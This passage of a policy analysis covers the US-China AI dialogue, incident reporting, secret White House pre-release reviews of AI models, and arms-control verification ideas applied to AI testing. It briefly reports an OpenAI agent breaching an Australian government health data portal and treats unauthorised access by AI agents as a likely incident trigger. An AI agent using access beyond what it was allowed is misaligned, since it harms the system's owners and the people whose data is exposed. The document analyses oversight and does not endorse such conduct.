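The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 includes such an exchange of methods among its aims. In a 10 November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

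The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry spoke only of "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the names probably cover the same subject, and each government can use its preferred name at home.

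The dialogue's start date is harder to establish. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Yet on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* records that Mao did not correct the premise or give a date, and told the reporter to ask the responsible department. The discrepancy may only reflect a division of labour between ministries.

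Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, but Xinhua's describes only a general proposal by Xi, so a Chinese official could later deny the military commitment without contradicting his government's account.

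The two sides also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

Vagueness about those points could be dangerous. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a Chinese ministry's systems and nobody in Washington called, officials in Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent was a likely trigger for a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic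 harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. A breach that harmed nobody would count as a likely trigger under Triolo's description but perhaps not under Chan's.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it never received. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protected sensitive information well enough. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations saw the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, but thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

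*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives a looser deadline, the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would meet only the second deadline. The United Daily News story also reports that both sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th, evidently of November.

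The Board of Trade, a parallel body, had already held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue went ahead on the 27th.

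## What can be verified, and what that does to trust

Two governments can show that they held a meeting by publishing its date and attendee list. Some facts about the release of an AI model would be just as easy to prove, but others would be hard to prove without revealing something dangerous.

### Four questions about a release decision

To check an informal release decision, an outsider has to establish whether officials made a request, what they asked for, whether the company complied, and what ended the arrangement. In the case of GPT-5.6, much of this stayed unclear even after the company confirmed the request.

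| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who could see that evidence | What is known about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials make a request? | A dated letter or email | The officials and the company, or a court if somebody sues | They did, according to OpenAI |
| What did they ask for? | The text of the request and any published criteria | The same people for the text, everyone for the criteria | A limited start; no criteria are public |
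| Did the company comply? | Access logs, compared with the agreed list of users | The company, its cloud provider and any evaluator they let in | It delayed the public launch; nobody outside has checked the early users |
| What ended the arrangement? | An evaluator's report and a letter withdrawing the request | The testers, the officials and the company | Sources and the White House disagree |

A letter can prove that officials made a request, but the absence of a letter doesn't prove that they made none, because they may have telephoned. A government that wanted people to believe its denials could require officials to log every request, including those made by phone, in a register open to an outside inspector. If an official denied making a request and the register had no entry for it, either the denial was true or someone had broken the rule.

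Access logs are good evidence of compliance, but they record accounts rather than people. They can show that an approved bank used the model on a certain day, but not whether an employee passed the answers to a friend.

The end of an arrangement is the hardest part to verify because it depends on officials' reasons. A report may show that a model passed its tests a day before officials relented, but it can't show whether they relented because of the tests or because the company's chief executive had called. A dated letter stating a reason would at least commit officials to one explanation.

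Fable is the best-documented case because Lutnick's letters establish the dates the ban began and ended. For the H200, outsiders have had to infer what happened from Nvidia's sales and reports of small deliveries.

### What the withheld records reveal

Protect Democracy's freedom-of-information suit over the unpublished review framework produced some evidence about the American requests. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied for the government on 30 October, and Protect Democracy posted the reply online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently confirms the refusal and adds that the two sides had reached an agreement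 about the request in September.

The government sent an index with its refusal that describes each record without disclosing the contents. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the messages identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. All are emails except one letter from the Commerce Department, which may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June with its annex of permitted Mythos users.

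That averages one message every three days for twelve weeks. The first dates from the day Altman told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. If the description is accurate, officials were clearing customers both before and after a White House official said in July that the scope of a release was entirely up to the company. The official could reply that clearing partners is different from approving a release. Government lawyers also had a reason to emphasise the officials' role, because they were arguing that the names came from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes.

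The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. To withhold it, the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which covers only properly classified information. Yet in August, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material need not be broadcast. Both positions could be right if the document contains both classified and unclassified material, but the government also says that it can't separate any part for release. A judge could examine that claim, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on it in the documents it reviewed.

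Protect Democracy had also asked which law authorises the reviews. The government identified a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but withheld that too. Developers therefore still don't know whether officials think the reviews need any legal authority.

### Why proof can be too revealing

The government's refusal may be excessive, but it responds to a real problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend so much on weapons when agreed limits could leave both sides better off. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own side win a war. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the spending, in their view, because a country can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

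In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. In each period, a secret programme costs *k* and works with probability *p*. If it works, the other side finds out at once. If it fails, monitoring detects the attempt with probability *d*. Let *G* be what the arming state would gain from the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and *R* the most that the other side can offer it for complying. If we ignore discounting, the state has no reason to cheat when

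[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)]*R* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

With invented figures of 100 for *G*, 40 for *R* and 4 for *k*, monitoring must detect at least 25% of failed attempts if a programme has a 20% chance of working in each period, and at least 83% if that chance is 40%. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore require much closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, above which the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If that limit were 50% in this example, the two states could reach a deal over the slower weapon but not the faster one.

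Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because giving them access to his palaces and security service would have put him in danger, whereas Baliga and Sjöström thought he was deliberately ambiguous. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials interpreted his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, but a refusal to be inspected is weaker evidence of guilt when the inspector is also a threat.

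In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a new treaty eliminating their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and this one did include inspections. The Americans devised a sensor for use at a missile factory. It would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that some cheating might go unnoticed, but they judged the system good enough.

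### Testing a model without exposing the test

A developer and its own government face a problem similar to the one between military rivals. If testers publish how a model broke into a browser, attackers learn where to look. If they publish their test questions, developers can easily train models to answer them. The developer also has commercial secrets to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on their work to explain why AI is a hard case. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. When a technology is closely tied to other sensitive activities, a close look reveals more secrets. AI has both problems, so *The Manhattan Trap* considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, although it gives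 limits on developing superintelligence a better chance.

Better tools may not help, because technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. But states may become more willing to accept intrusive checks as their fear of AI grows. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that they would accept less intrusion under AI treaties than under nuclear ones because AI security was then a fairly low priority. Trump and Xi have since discussed it at two meetings.

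These obstacles mostly concern what a model can do and how its developer built it. The date of a government request reveals almost nothing about either, and neither does a letter ending the request, unless it describes the tests. The reasons for keeping dangerous capabilities secret therefore don't justify hiding whether officials intervened.

Several designs would let outsiders learn something about a review while protecting its contents.

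| What officials could publish | What would stay hidden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that they reviewed the model, with dates | The tests, the results and the threshold | A superficial review looks the same as a thorough one |
| Whether the model crossed a secret threshold | The score and the tests | A developer that submits many versions could work out the threshold |
| Scores on tests that are already public | The classified tests | Developers can train for the public ones |
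| An unclassified account with a classified annex | Details of capabilities and tests | Officials decide what goes in the annex |

Even a notice that a review had taken place would be an improvement. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. The public learned from Altman that OpenAI had submitted Astra. A notice could reveal that a launch was near, but officials could avoid this by publishing it on launch day.

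The yes-or-no result works like the missile sensor. But a developer could submit versions of different strength and use each answer to halve the range in which the threshold might lie. Ten answers would shrink that range to about a thousandth of its original size, so officials would have to limit the number of submissions.

Government testers have published scores on public tests before. In December 2024, American and British government testers jointly published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that they had carried out before its full release. The American part included 40 publicly available hacking challenges.

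In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Officials could also prove that they had not changed the standard after seeing a particular model. Before the review, they would put the tests and threshold through a cryptographic hash function, with some random text added to prevent guessing, and publish the resulting short fingerprint. A court or inspector who was later shown the originals could check that they matched the fingerprint. This would establish when officials chose the standard, though not whether it was sensible.

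A defender of secrecy might answer that harmless details become dangerous in combination. In 2026, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office withdrew its published reports from public access. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The danger is plausible, but the office had a legal duty to publish its annual reports, and some of the removed material had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copies. Critics were suspicious because the Pentagon had also cut the office's staff by about 74%.

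Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the AI review's secrecy by arguing that testers can't yet certify a model as safe. The review's real use, it argues, is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, an advantage any government would want to keep private. If that is right, publishing the results would tell people less about safety than critics hope, and nobody should treat a completed review as a safety certificate. Officials could say so without revealing anything secret.

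### The US testing centre stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish some of its findings. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the new executive order. The story relies on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally and that some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. The reason for the instruction could therefore be caution about security, a contest between offices, or both.

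The centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had still not resumed publication in November. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story doesn't identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CAISSI had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

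Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. The story gives no example of this, but an informal reporting line would make it hard to detect. A formal one would at least leave a record of which report went to whom, and a later inquiry could compare the scientists' version with the one officials acted on.

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money, both of which it lacks. It receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts that at about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the June ban, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Because nobody has to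 act on CAISI's findings, it might benefit considerably from White House support.

This is a fair argument for a closer relationship, but it isn't a reason for the centre to stop publishing. At the time of Transformer's July article, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the British prime minister's AI adviser, and AISI still published findings.

For now, the public learns what the American testers think largely from the companies they test. Readers know that CAISI's researchers thought highly of Fable's safeguards because Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to pass on praise.

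### Public records in Britain, Europe and Illinois

Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have discovered some that weren't listed, since officials had told it not to publish its assessments and may have wanted the companies to keep quiet as well.

AISI's published evaluations can show what a model could do, and how well its safeguards held, when it was tested. But the institute can't compel access to a model, so it can't test one that a developer or the White House withholds. Its results also can't show whether a developer complied with an American request or why officials dropped one.

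Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A formal demand for information under the Act must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, so the company has a dated document that it can take to court. OpenAI is not known to have had such a document in June. The public may see much less than the company does, because the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission's powers are limited to the European market, so it probably has little power over a model that a developer uses only inside the United States. It has no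 authority over the White House, so it could learn that a company delayed a launch without learning who had asked for the delay.

Illinois law requires audits of AI developers. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes that the companies in the White House accord also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A company can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than a legal duty. An auditor with access to internal records can compare a developer's written safety policy with what its employees did, which AISI can't do by testing a model. However, an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. An audit would also reveal an official's phone call only if someone at the company had made a note of it and the auditor had a reason to look.

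### Trust in a company, a government and a process

Different records support trust in companies and trust in governments. Audits and access logs can help people check whether a company keeps its word and describes its models honestly. To check whether officials use their influence for the reasons they give, people need dated requests and explanations, which the US government has mostly withheld.

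Trust in a process is the expectation that similar companies will get similar treatment, whoever runs them or holds office. The Associated Press gives the example of American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. A buyer can use the results without trusting the manufacturer.

Foreign customers of AI companies need much the same assurance. The five senators warned that governments and businesses might adopt Chinese models if they thought a "black-box" process in Washington could suddenly cut off American ones. The senators were making a prediction and had a political interest in criticising the administration, but the June ban gave customers a reason to worry that was unrelated to Anthropic's honesty.

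Verification also moves trust from one party to another. Most people will never read an access log, so they have to trust whoever reads it for them. Coe and Vaynman note that an outside monitor could avoid the conflict between openness and security by reporting only whether a state complied, but both sides would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that no spy had penetrated it. If the American testers answer informally to the White House and publish nothing, the public can trust their work only as far as it trusts the White House.

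Many Americans had little trust in AI companies or regulators before the decisions on Mythos, GPT-5.6 and the H200. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In September 2026, CBS News reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure appropriate uses of AI. The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and people could have given CBS the pessimistic answer because they thought officials were dishonest, incompetent or unable to control the technology.

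Neither of these results measures trust in a process. To measure it, a pollster could describe the same model to two groups, telling one that officials had reviewed it in secret and the other that officials had published their criteria and the dates of the review. The pollster could then ask both groups whether they would want their hospital to use the model.
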